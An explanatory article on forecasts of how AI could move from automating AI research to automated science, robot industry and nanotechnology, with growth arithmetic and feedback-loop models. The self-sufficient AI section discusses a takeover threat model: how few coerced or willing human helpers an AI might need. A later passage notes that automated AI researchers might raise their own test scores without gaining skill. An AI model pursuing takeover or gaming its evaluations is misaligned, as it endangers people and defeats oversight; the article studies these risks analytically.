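# From human-level AI to automated science and industry: the stages, their bottlenecks and the forecasts

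## What lies between human-level AI and an automated economy?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the cognitive work of human professionals. Many forecasters treat its arrival as the start of a longer process. AI would take over research on AI itself, then research in other sciences, and then, through robots, physical work such as mining ore and building factories. Finally, it would develop technologies close to the limits that physics allows. Each stage needs things that the one before it doesn't, so a person can expect AI research to be automated and still think that a robot economy is a century away.

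Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in an interview with AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra that some thoughtful people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or higher. He added that their views don't converge even after they hear each other's reasons.

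Part of the trouble is that people use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean different things. Cotra once sat on a DealBook panel with venture capitalists and technologists. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists said yes. A few questions later, eight panellists said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. The two views are hard to reconcile. When Cotra pressed some of the panellists, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said that AGI more or less exists already.

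In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain of the same confusion among executives, researchers and politicians, and they consider AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. The term "human-level AI" is not much better unless the writer states the threshold.

### Stating the threshold

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a strict threshold called top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI. Such an AI beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task that a person could do remotely from a computer, while working at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. The experts in the comparison get only the AI tools that were public by January 2023, because an expert who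 could hand every question to the AI being tested would always tie with it.

Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as the human experts. He changed this because, once AI beat the experts, wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers hardly cared which they hired. A commenter pointed out another problem. Engineers in the chip supply chain know a great deal about their own operations, and an AI might need a month on the job to learn it. Read literally, the definition could therefore put TEDAI long after AI had overtaken people at everything important. Greenblatt now excludes such narrow, job-specific experience.

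TEDAI is a threshold for desk work only. A system could pass it and be unable to change a tyre.

Takeoff speed is the time between two stated levels of AI capability or automation. According to *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the term commonly covers the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. Neither endpoint is precise. AI Impacts lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Tom Davidson, who now works at the Oxford research institute Forethought, uses different endpoints. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, his 2023 model has AI going from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. That would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, but Bostrom was timing a different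 interval, so a takeoff figure can't be interpreted unless both endpoints are stated.

### The stages in brief

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* divides the process into an intelligence explosion, a technological explosion and an industrial explosion. Automated AI research comes early because it happens almost entirely on computers. Automated science extends the same AI labour to biology, materials and other fields, where many questions require physical experiments. Automated physical work needs many robots, or at first people who follow an AI's instructions. Technologies near physical limits, including nanotechnology, come later still. Cotra's examples are spacecraft that approach the speed of light and useful machines that copy themselves as quickly as bacteria do.

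Her own guess is that TEDAI will arrive in the early 2030s. Such systems could use human physical labour to build robots for themselves, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials. She is very uncertain about how hard that last part will be.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Most of the argument about speed is about doubling times. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* per year doubles every ln 2 / *g* years, or about 0.693 / *g*. The doubling time is about 35 years at a continuous rate of 2% a year and about one year at a continuous rate of 70%.

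A continuous growth rate is lower than the equivalent yearly percentage reported in the news, because growth compounds within the year. A continuous rate of 0.7 multiplies output by *e*^0.7, or about 2, over twelve months, which is yearly growth of about 100%. The natural logarithm of the yearly multiple gives the continuous rate. Yearly growth of 1,000% multiplies output by 11, so the continuous rate is ln 11, or about 2.4.

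| Yearly growth | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 690 years |
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years |
| 2.3% | 0.023 | 30 years |
| 19% | 0.17 | 4 years |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 1,000% | 2.4 | 3.5 months |

Wiblin's range therefore runs from an economy that doubles every 30 years to one that doubles every three and a half months. At 1,000% annual growth, an economy would become about twenty times larger in fifteen months, which would take 150 years at 2%.

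Each row assumes exponential growth, meaning a constant growth rate. Some forecasters expect *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 48 months in total. No real economy can double forever, so the arithmetic only shows that such growth would continue until it reached some limit, and that it could do so soon.

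### Two readings of economic history

Cotra thinks people who know the same facts disagree so much because they start from different outside views, meaning they use different stretches of the past as a guide to the future.

Those who expect little change point out that the richest economies have grown at about 2% a year for the last 100 to 150 years. Electricity, radio, television, the washing machine and the computer all arrived in that period, and none produced a visible jump in the growth figures. Mainstream economists often say that new technology keeps growth at 2%, and that growth would have slowed without it. On this view, AI is the next invention that will sustain that rate. Those who hold this view also suspect, more generally, that things take longer than planned and that simple accounts of rapid change always leave out something that slows it down.

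People who expect explosive change point to how growth has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Cotra puts growth around 3000 BC at perhaps 0.1% a year, compared with 2% today. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. According to 80,000 Hours, growth has held steady for the past century because population stopped rising in line with output. If output could again buy more workers, in the form of AIs and robots, the acceleration would resume.

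Each camp also has a theory of why the other is wrong. The slow camp points out that people have predicted revolutions many times before. The fast camp thinks its opponents cite "bottlenecks" by reflex, and argues that particular bottlenecks, when examined, might hold growth below 1,000% but give no reason to expect a ceiling at 2%, or even at 10%.

Neither record settles the matter. Figures for the ancient economy are shaky, as the slow camp says, though both camps accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth a lot. Every technology in the 150-year record still needed people to operate it, so that record is poor evidence about machines that don't. But the fast camp's argument depends on AI and robots doing everything involved in making more AI and robots. If AI masters only desk work, people remain the scarce input and the 150-year record looks like a much better guide.

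### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve or multiply AI.

The software loop needs no new chips. AI does the work of the technical staff at a company such as OpenAI, finding better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a model after training. These improvements produce a more capable AI, which does the same work better. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months, although fine-tuning and similar improvements are faster.

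In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips let AI companies train and run better AI, which designs better chips. A new design adds computing power only after factories adopt it and print a stock of chips, which takes many months. The delay varies even within this loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, but an advance in ASML's lithography machines requires building and installing new machines first.

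The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips run more AIs that design better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build. Lags are longer in feedback loops that require more physical things to be made before an improvement feeds back.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect automation to proceed in the same order. AI companies can generate their own training data about software work and watch their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on knowledge passed from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which they describe as a relatively slow area of AI. Cotra disagrees about robotics, which she says seems to be progressing pretty quickly whenever she checks in on it.

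A closed loop accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then has more than twice the resources behind it. If the output less than doubles, progress jumps when the automation happens and then slows down. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war, the three researchers put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, though they call these numbers very rough. The software loop has the shortest lag but the lowest estimated chance of accelerating. Chip production has the highest because twice as many robots can build about twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would make output more than double.

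This allows for quite different futures. In the "rapid" scenario, software alone brings an enormous gain within months, and the resulting AI shortens the lags in the hardware loops. In the "bumpy" scenario, the software explosion stalls after improving effective computing power (chips and software efficiency together) about a thousandfold, and the hardware loops start slowly some time later. In the "gradual" scenario, AI progress doesn't accelerate until robots build chip factories. So if the software loop fizzles out, a quick explosion is ruled out, but a slower one is still possible.

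### From one jump to a sequence

The original argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He favoured building one, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. Design is the only step in his core argument, which doesn't require anyone to build a factory.

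In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how quickly a generally intelligent AI could improve itself, in blog posts later collected in their ebook. They called very quick self-improvement "foom". In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected a sudden break around the time AIs could do AI theory, and thought that a slow takeoff would need many things to go exactly right. Hanson also expected very fast change eventually, but not from a single system that improved itself in isolation. One reader objected under Yudkowsky's post that he seemed to imagine an AI sitting in a cellar and thinking, with little input from the world. Much of the current argument about experiments and factories develops that objection. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two also held a live debate in June 2011, and Hanson wrote a further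 post in 2014.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that takeoff will be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so Christiano expected a slightly worse AGI to come first and already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Annual growth would pass through about 19%, the rate that doubles output in four years, on its way to 100%. Even this slow takeoff would be by far the fastest growth in history. It also implies that AI has large effects sooner than in a fast takeoff, because the weaker systems matter. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

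80,000 Hours judges that few people now expect foom overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. The "faster" camp it describes expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The "slower" camp expects the intelligence, technological and industrial explosions to build up over five to twenty years, mostly through chips and robots. Cotra still finds the single-jump picture in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where superintelligence appears rather suddenly and can have extreme physical effects almost at once, for example through nanotechnology.

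Some forecasters now date the stages separately. Cotra uses "parity" to mean the point where losing the AIs would hurt a field more than losing the humans. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt put his median for parity in AI research at early 2031. His median for parity across the physical industries behind AI, including the ability to win wars, was late 2034. Cotra's medians for roughly the same two milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032.

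Subtracting one median date from another gives a misleading takeoff speed. Each milestone might take a very long time to reach, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later milestone's median further out. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and TEDAI are about 3.5 years apart, yet he expects a wait of around 1.75 years between them if parity comes before 2035. He described a similar gap to Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. His median was 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats every human at any job, but once he saw the first, he would expect the second probably within a year.

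## Where does one stage end and the next begin, and what does each require?

Cotra marks the stages with a thought experiment. Take all the humans out of a sector of the economy, or all the machines, and estimate how far output falls. In every major sector, removing the humans has always cost 100% of output. Farmers have far more machinery than they did in 1000 AD, but with nobody to run it the combine harvesters would stand idle. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra sets three thresholds for how that could change:

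- *Adequacy*: machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- *Parity*: losing the AIs would lower output more than losing the humans.
- *Supremacy*: removing the humans would raise output.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use a computer alone. A person with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by always playing the move their own computer recommends.

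### A worked example

An imaginary AI lab makes 100 units of research progress a year with its staff and AIs working together. It would make 30 units without the AIs and 50 without the staff. The lab is past adequacy, because the AIs would still make progress without the staff. It is also past parity, because losing the AIs would reduce progress by 70 units, while losing the staff would reduce it by only 50. It is a long way from supremacy, which would require the AIs alone to make more than 100 units.

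The lab also falls short of what Cotra calls "full automation of AI R&D". She defined that as the point where the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose no more than about 25% of its rate of progress. To meet that definition, the invented lab would need to make at least 75 units without its staff. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and places full automation under this definition somewhat beyond parity.

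The two losses in the example add up to 120 units, more than the lab makes, because people and machines are complements. Some of the output needs both, so it counts towards both losses. Farming is an extreme case. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. The losses are small where people and machines can replace each other. A lab that could make 90 units with either one alone would lose only 10 by giving up the other.

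Parity is therefore a poor guide to how well AIs would manage alone. A lab that produced 1 unit of output without its AIs and 2 without its staff would have passed parity, even if losing either one would eliminate nearly all its output.

### Six milestones

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers chips, the factories that make them (fabs), the firms that equip the fabs, power plants, and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Three thresholds in two sectors give six milestones.

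At research adequacy, AIs working without humans would still make some progress on AI. Cotra thinks today's agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she allows that tens of thousands of them, writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code", might push the field forward a little over several years. A company has no reason to hand its research to AIs that can barely do it, so nobody is likely to test this, and research adequacy could pass unnoticed. By research parity, AI labour would be equivalent to millions of researchers, compared with the thousands in the field now, and at research supremacy human researchers would only get in the way.

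Production adequacy means that mines, fabs and power plants could produce at least some new AI hardware with nobody working in them. At production parity, losing its people would hurt the sector less than losing its AIs. Production supremacy is much more extreme, and Cotra thinks it implies supremacy in practically any physical contest whose result an alien could judge, such as launching something into space or terraforming a planet. By then, every country's military would depend entirely on machines.

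The definitions fix the order of the stages within each sector. At parity, losing the humans would reduce output by less than losing the AIs would. Losing the AIs can't reduce output by more than 100%, so losing the humans must reduce it by less than 100%, which means the AIs can produce something alone. The definitions don't put research before production, though, so that order is a forecast.

The thresholds also affect how to read evidence about AI research today. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. But heavy use of AI mostly shows how much a company would lose without it, and is much weaker evidence of how well the AIs would do without the staff.

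Task lists have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. If AIs could do every task but one, and research couldn't continue without that one, the company would still not have reached adequacy.

### From AI research to other work

Cotra expects automated research to produce AIs that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. Those skills would include operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacture. AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. She guesses that the first research milestones are a few years away.

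Tom Reed disputes this step in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that AIs get good at what they can practise, and that in most fields AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice, and Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary rather than games. Better learning methods don't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

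Reed thinks simulated practice doesn't help much either, because AIs that have never done a task can't tell whether they are improving at it. He points out that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Automated researchers in a data centre might therefore raise their own test scores without gaining the skills the tests are supposed to measure.

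Reed's case looks strongest in areas such as elections and sales, where success depends on what other people want. Feedback from a fab is clearer, since a chip either works or doesn't, but the AIs would still need access to the fab. People also start new jobs without data about them and learn as they go, so AIs that learned as quickly might need only weeks of practice. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could develop such a learning method, because they would lack varied, real problems to test it on. Much of the disagreement is about how long the practice would take and whether anything short of wide commercial use could provide it.

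Greenblatt expects more of the skill to carry over. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he imagines AIs being good scientists in general and extremely good in some narrow areas. He still thinks AI might replace Patel's video editors at around the time it fully automates AI research, and only later outmanoeuvre the politicians of 1940s Texas. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, he says that fully automating AI research probably takes less capability than reaching TEDAI, his threshold for AI that beats top experts at desk work. TEDAI might require fixing every weakness that AIs have relative to people, including weak vision, but a system could do AI research without fixing them all.

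### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" on Planned Obsolescence, a milestone that covers the whole chain of production. She defined it as a set of AI systems, along with its physical infrastructure, that if every human suddenly died could keep making more copies of itself until growth reached hard physical limits.

Such a population would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and chips. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same hardware. After that it would need more hardware, which means mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips, and building data centres and power plants. To keep growing over many orders of magnitude, it would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with its own pollution and protect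 itself against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks that would take science well beyond what people know now.

Self-sufficiency requires a little more than production adequacy. In a hypothetical case, if unaided machines made enough chips each year to replace 5% of their stock while 20% wore out, they would have reached adequacy, but their stock would shrink by 15% a year. Production supremacy requires much more than self-sufficiency, because a self-sufficient population of machines could be slower and clumsier than one with human help, as long as it kept growing.

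It is hard to say where AI production ends and the rest of the economy begins. Clara Collier raised this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI. Collier noted that someone has to mine the ores and arrange transport, and that the many suppliers further up the chain may have less reason to automate than a chip company. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of this work, much as one AI model now handles both programming and essays.

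Cotra also suggested weaker milestones, defined by how many people an AI population still needs and how skilled they must be. In one version, the AIs need a thousand unskilled workers, who wear head cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but says nobody has mapped the production chain in enough detail to count them. Lee thinks the number will stay well above thousands for a long time, partly because the tasks are geographically scattered. For example, a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be there.

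The number of people an AI would need matters to Cotra because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that needs a million people needs the cooperation of something like a society, while one that needs only a few hundred might manage with a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Takeover might not require self-sufficiency, since AIs could conceivably hold power while people still did essential physical work for them. But if the AIs killed everyone before they could do without people, they would not survive.

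### What AI could do and what firms have installed

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI might have every skill needed to run the world's power plants while people still ran them. If those people all died, the AI would have to build and install the robots it needed before the grid failed, so it might not be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition.

Even with perfect control software, the supply of parts could limit how many robots are built. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, output of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 robots a year. That is about thirty times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

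Some definitions of capability allow time for deployment. When Greenblatt rates how much an AI speeds up research labour, he assumes that people have had a reasonable period, such as six months, to fit it into their work. In Davidson's takeoff model, a task is "readily" automatable if firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of making it a priority. One reader of Greenblatt's post thought a year was too long, because the milestones may be only months apart.

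Cotra expects the AI industry to close the gap between capability and use within a couple of years of the capability arriving. The industry is lightly regulated and adopts technology quickly, and AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that automated too slowly. She also thinks earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work by then, so installing the newest ones would be quick. But if Reed is right that AIs would gain many of their skills on the job, capability and use can't be separated so neatly.

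Cotra also foresees a period in which AIs do most of the research and robots are common, but people still do occasional tasks along the chain. Nobody would know for certain whether the AIs and robots could keep working without human help.

### Three industrial stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the physical side differently, into three stages based on who or what does the manual work. They describe their paper, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), as a rough research note.

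In the stage of *AI-directed human labour*, people do the physical work and AI tells them how. An AI might watch and advise each worker in real time through a phone's camera and microphone. It could also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. This requires no new robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come first. They estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold, partly because office workers would move into manual jobs. This gain can happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently and, unlike robots, can't be manufactured.

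By Cotra's thresholds, AIs could be making every decision in the economy before physical production had reached even adequacy. If AI direction raised output tenfold but every product still needed human hands at some point, losing the AIs would cut output by 90%, while losing the people would cut it by 100%.

In the stage of *fully autonomous robot factories*, robots take over manual work from people. A large collection of machines would make parts for one another until the collection could reproduce everything in it, though no single robot would need to copy itself. The factories could then use their output to expand production without waiting for more workers. The change would be gradual. People would keep the tasks they were best at relative to robots, and eventually robots would outperform the best manual workers at all of them.

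In the *nanotechnology* stage, very small machines build a very wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar put it last because they think large machines will reach a limit on how fast they can build things, and small objects are quicker to build. Unlike the earlier boundaries, this one depends on the size and speed of the machines, and people may have stopped working in production long before then.

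Davidson and Hadshar don't regard any stage as inevitable, since people could choose to stop. They assume plentiful AI labour that is no more capable than top human experts. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* challenged this assumption on a discussion forum, arguing that strong superintelligence might emerge from existing chips and have little need for ordinary robots. Even without it, the reader added, AI-designed organisms that multiplied like fruit flies and merged into large working bodies might arrive before nanotechnology. Another reader replied that designing such organisms would itself take superintelligence. One author granted some chance of skipping the robot stage and agreed to count small-scale biotechnology alongside nanotechnology.

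### Which claims stand or fall separately

A robot economy has two main technical requirements. The first is general robotics, meaning that AI-controlled machines can do the full range of physical work. The second is reproducible capital, meaning that those machines, with the buildings, chips and power they use, can make more of all these things and their components. Someone must also choose to build such an economy, and governments must allow it.

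In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues for such an explosion without assuming new technology or AI that improves itself to superintelligence. He starts from AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation. He reasons that such an AI must already be good at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and so would have the skills to operate a robot. He also argues that the machine bodies are mostly good enough, since operators have used remote manipulators for skilled work with radioactive material since the late 1940s.

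That record supports Binder on some tasks, but it doesn't show that robots can do every industrial job cheaply and without constant repair, which Lee doubts. Binder's version requires less automation than a complete robot economy, though. An industrial sector that builds more of itself must automate construction, machining and assembly, but it can grow even if AI never replaces doctors or babysitters.

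This does not involve nanotechnology, which Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), deliberately excludes. The series starts by assuming that labour is free, so growth depends only on how fast existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. The first three parts use only production methods that industry uses now or has used at scale. Part 4 introduces more advanced technology, beginning with energy.

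A robot economy could develop without a software-only explosion. Human researchers with more chips might bring AI to human level over several decades, and robots could follow. Software could also improve explosively inside data centres while robotics lagged or governments refused to permit robot factories. And AIs could take over AI research without any explosion, if the software feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself.

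Nanotechnology could also come before robot factories. In her discussion with Lee, Cotra described superintelligent systems in a data centre that direct people and robots in laboratory work until they produce small, self-copying, partly biological machines. This would skip the robot stage and could make AI self-sufficient without millions of humanoids. It requires AI far more capable than the best experts, access to laboratories, and molecular machines that are physically possible. Either route could fail without the other, because such machines might be impossible or robots might prove too clumsy or expensive. But both routes depend on very capable AI, so a long stall in AI progress would count against both.

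The table lists the claims behind each stage and an observation that would refute them. Most of these observations can't be made until AI is far more capable than it is now.

| Stage | Required claims | Observation that would refute them |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AIs can do every task that progress in AI depends on | AIs match experts on most research tasks, but projects without people keep stalling |
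| Software-only explosion | Automated AI research; each doubling of research input more than doubles its output | AIs take over the research, and progress jumps once and then slows |
| AI-directed human labour | AI can plan and instruct physical work; people follow the instructions | Firms use expert-level AI direction widely, and output per worker barely rises |
| Robot economy | General robotics; reproducible capital; permission and investment | Despite capable AI and heavy investment, essential physical tasks still need people |
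| Self-sufficient AI | Machines can maintain and expand all AI production, and firms have installed them | The number of people that an AI population needs stops falling well above zero |
| Nanotechnology after robots | General-purpose, self-copying molecular machines are possible; large-scale industry helps to develop them | Physics or repeated experiments rule out such machines |
| Nanotechnology without a robot stage | The same machines are possible; superintelligent AI can develop them with existing laboratories | Superintelligent AI with ample laboratory access makes little progress until industry has expanded |

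## How much does AI speed up once AI does AI research?

Once an AI company has automated its research, better software lets it run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and they can then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Progress keeps speeding up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

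The usual measure of software progress is *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power (or "compute") needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

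### How the doubling times change

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency twice, which makes the software four times as efficient.

Doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

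Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With *r* = 2, the next one needs about 1.41 times as much research, but twice as many AIs are working on it, so it takes 8.5 months. The one after that takes 6 months. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so even with twice as many AIs, it takes twice as long.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings (months) |
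|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 12, 34, 96 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 |

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. Real researchers duplicate each other's work. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 model of innovation that most of the recent papers adapt:

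d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model *r* equals λ/β. When AI does the research on fixed chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, so the total exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if this exponent is above 1, which again requires *r* to be above 1. For a given *r*, duplicated effort (λ below 1) slows the acceleration. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last if λ = 0.5, compared with 0.71 times if there is no duplication (λ = 1).

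Passing the threshold needn't produce a dramatic speed-up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the whole infinite series of doublings would take about nine years at *r* = 1.2 and just under three and a half years at *r* = 2. Real software would reach its limits before completing the series. Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or roughly 40 doublings, but the uncertainty is large.

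The starting speed matters too. Suppose efficiency used to double every 12 months, and automation speeds up research so much that the next doubling takes one month. With *r* = 0.5, the loop is too weak to accelerate, so the following doublings take two, four and eight months. The first year still contains more than three years of software progress at the old pace. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers the initial speed-up, the returns to later research and the distance to the limits together. It gives a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year.

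### Estimates of *r*

Published estimates are close to the threshold. Forethought cites Epoch AI's figures of 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of software, and Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, *r* equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both have tripled each year, so *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

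Neither growth rate is well known. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain, so the estimate also includes anything else they leave out, such as better training data. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For all stages of development combined, Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another, by Anson Ho, of tenfold. A tenfold gain would raise *r* from 1 to about 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

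Research effort is even harder to measure from outside the leading AI companies. Their headcounts have grown two- to threefold a year, but these include people who do no research. No public figure shows how much the companies spend on running AI as a research assistant.

Staff and chips also grew at similar rates over the period the data cover. If a company tripled both and made faster progress, we can't tell from the data how much progress it would have made with the extra people alone. This is a serious gap because a software-only explosion would multiply the researchers without adding chips.

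### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to runs that didn't directly produce a public model, and only 10% to the final training of models. If AI labour grew to the equivalent of millions of researchers but the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run only a tiny share of the experiments.

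How much a fixed supply of chips slows progress depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Doubling the AI workforce on fixed chips then raises research effort by 41% instead of 100%. If *r* was measured at 2 while staff and chips were growing together, adding AI researchers alone would produce steady exponential growth with no acceleration. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips were busy.

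In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace one input with the other, using changes in the inputs' relative prices. Their findings were inconclusive.

One reply to the objection is that more thought can go into each experiment, so that researchers catch errors before a run starts or stop a hopeless one early. Another is that experiments need less compute as software becomes more efficient. By definition, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so the same chips can train twice as many such models. This helps much less if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest model, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs.

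A related worry is that some good ideas may help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pretraining had been faster at the largest scales (about 2.5-fold a year) than at small scales (1.5-fold). Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* further to 1,000 has no effect.

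But researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for ideas that don't need larger runs. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

The supply of AI chips won't stay fixed in practice, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Rising revenue can pay for more chips, but AI investment can't outgrow the economy forever. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

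The cleanest test would be for AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But even good answers would cover only modest changes, and they would become a less reliable guide as the ratio of researchers to chips moved further from anything companies have tried.

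### Several loops at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models more than software. It includes several research sectors, where progress in one speeds up progress in the others, and an economy whose output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

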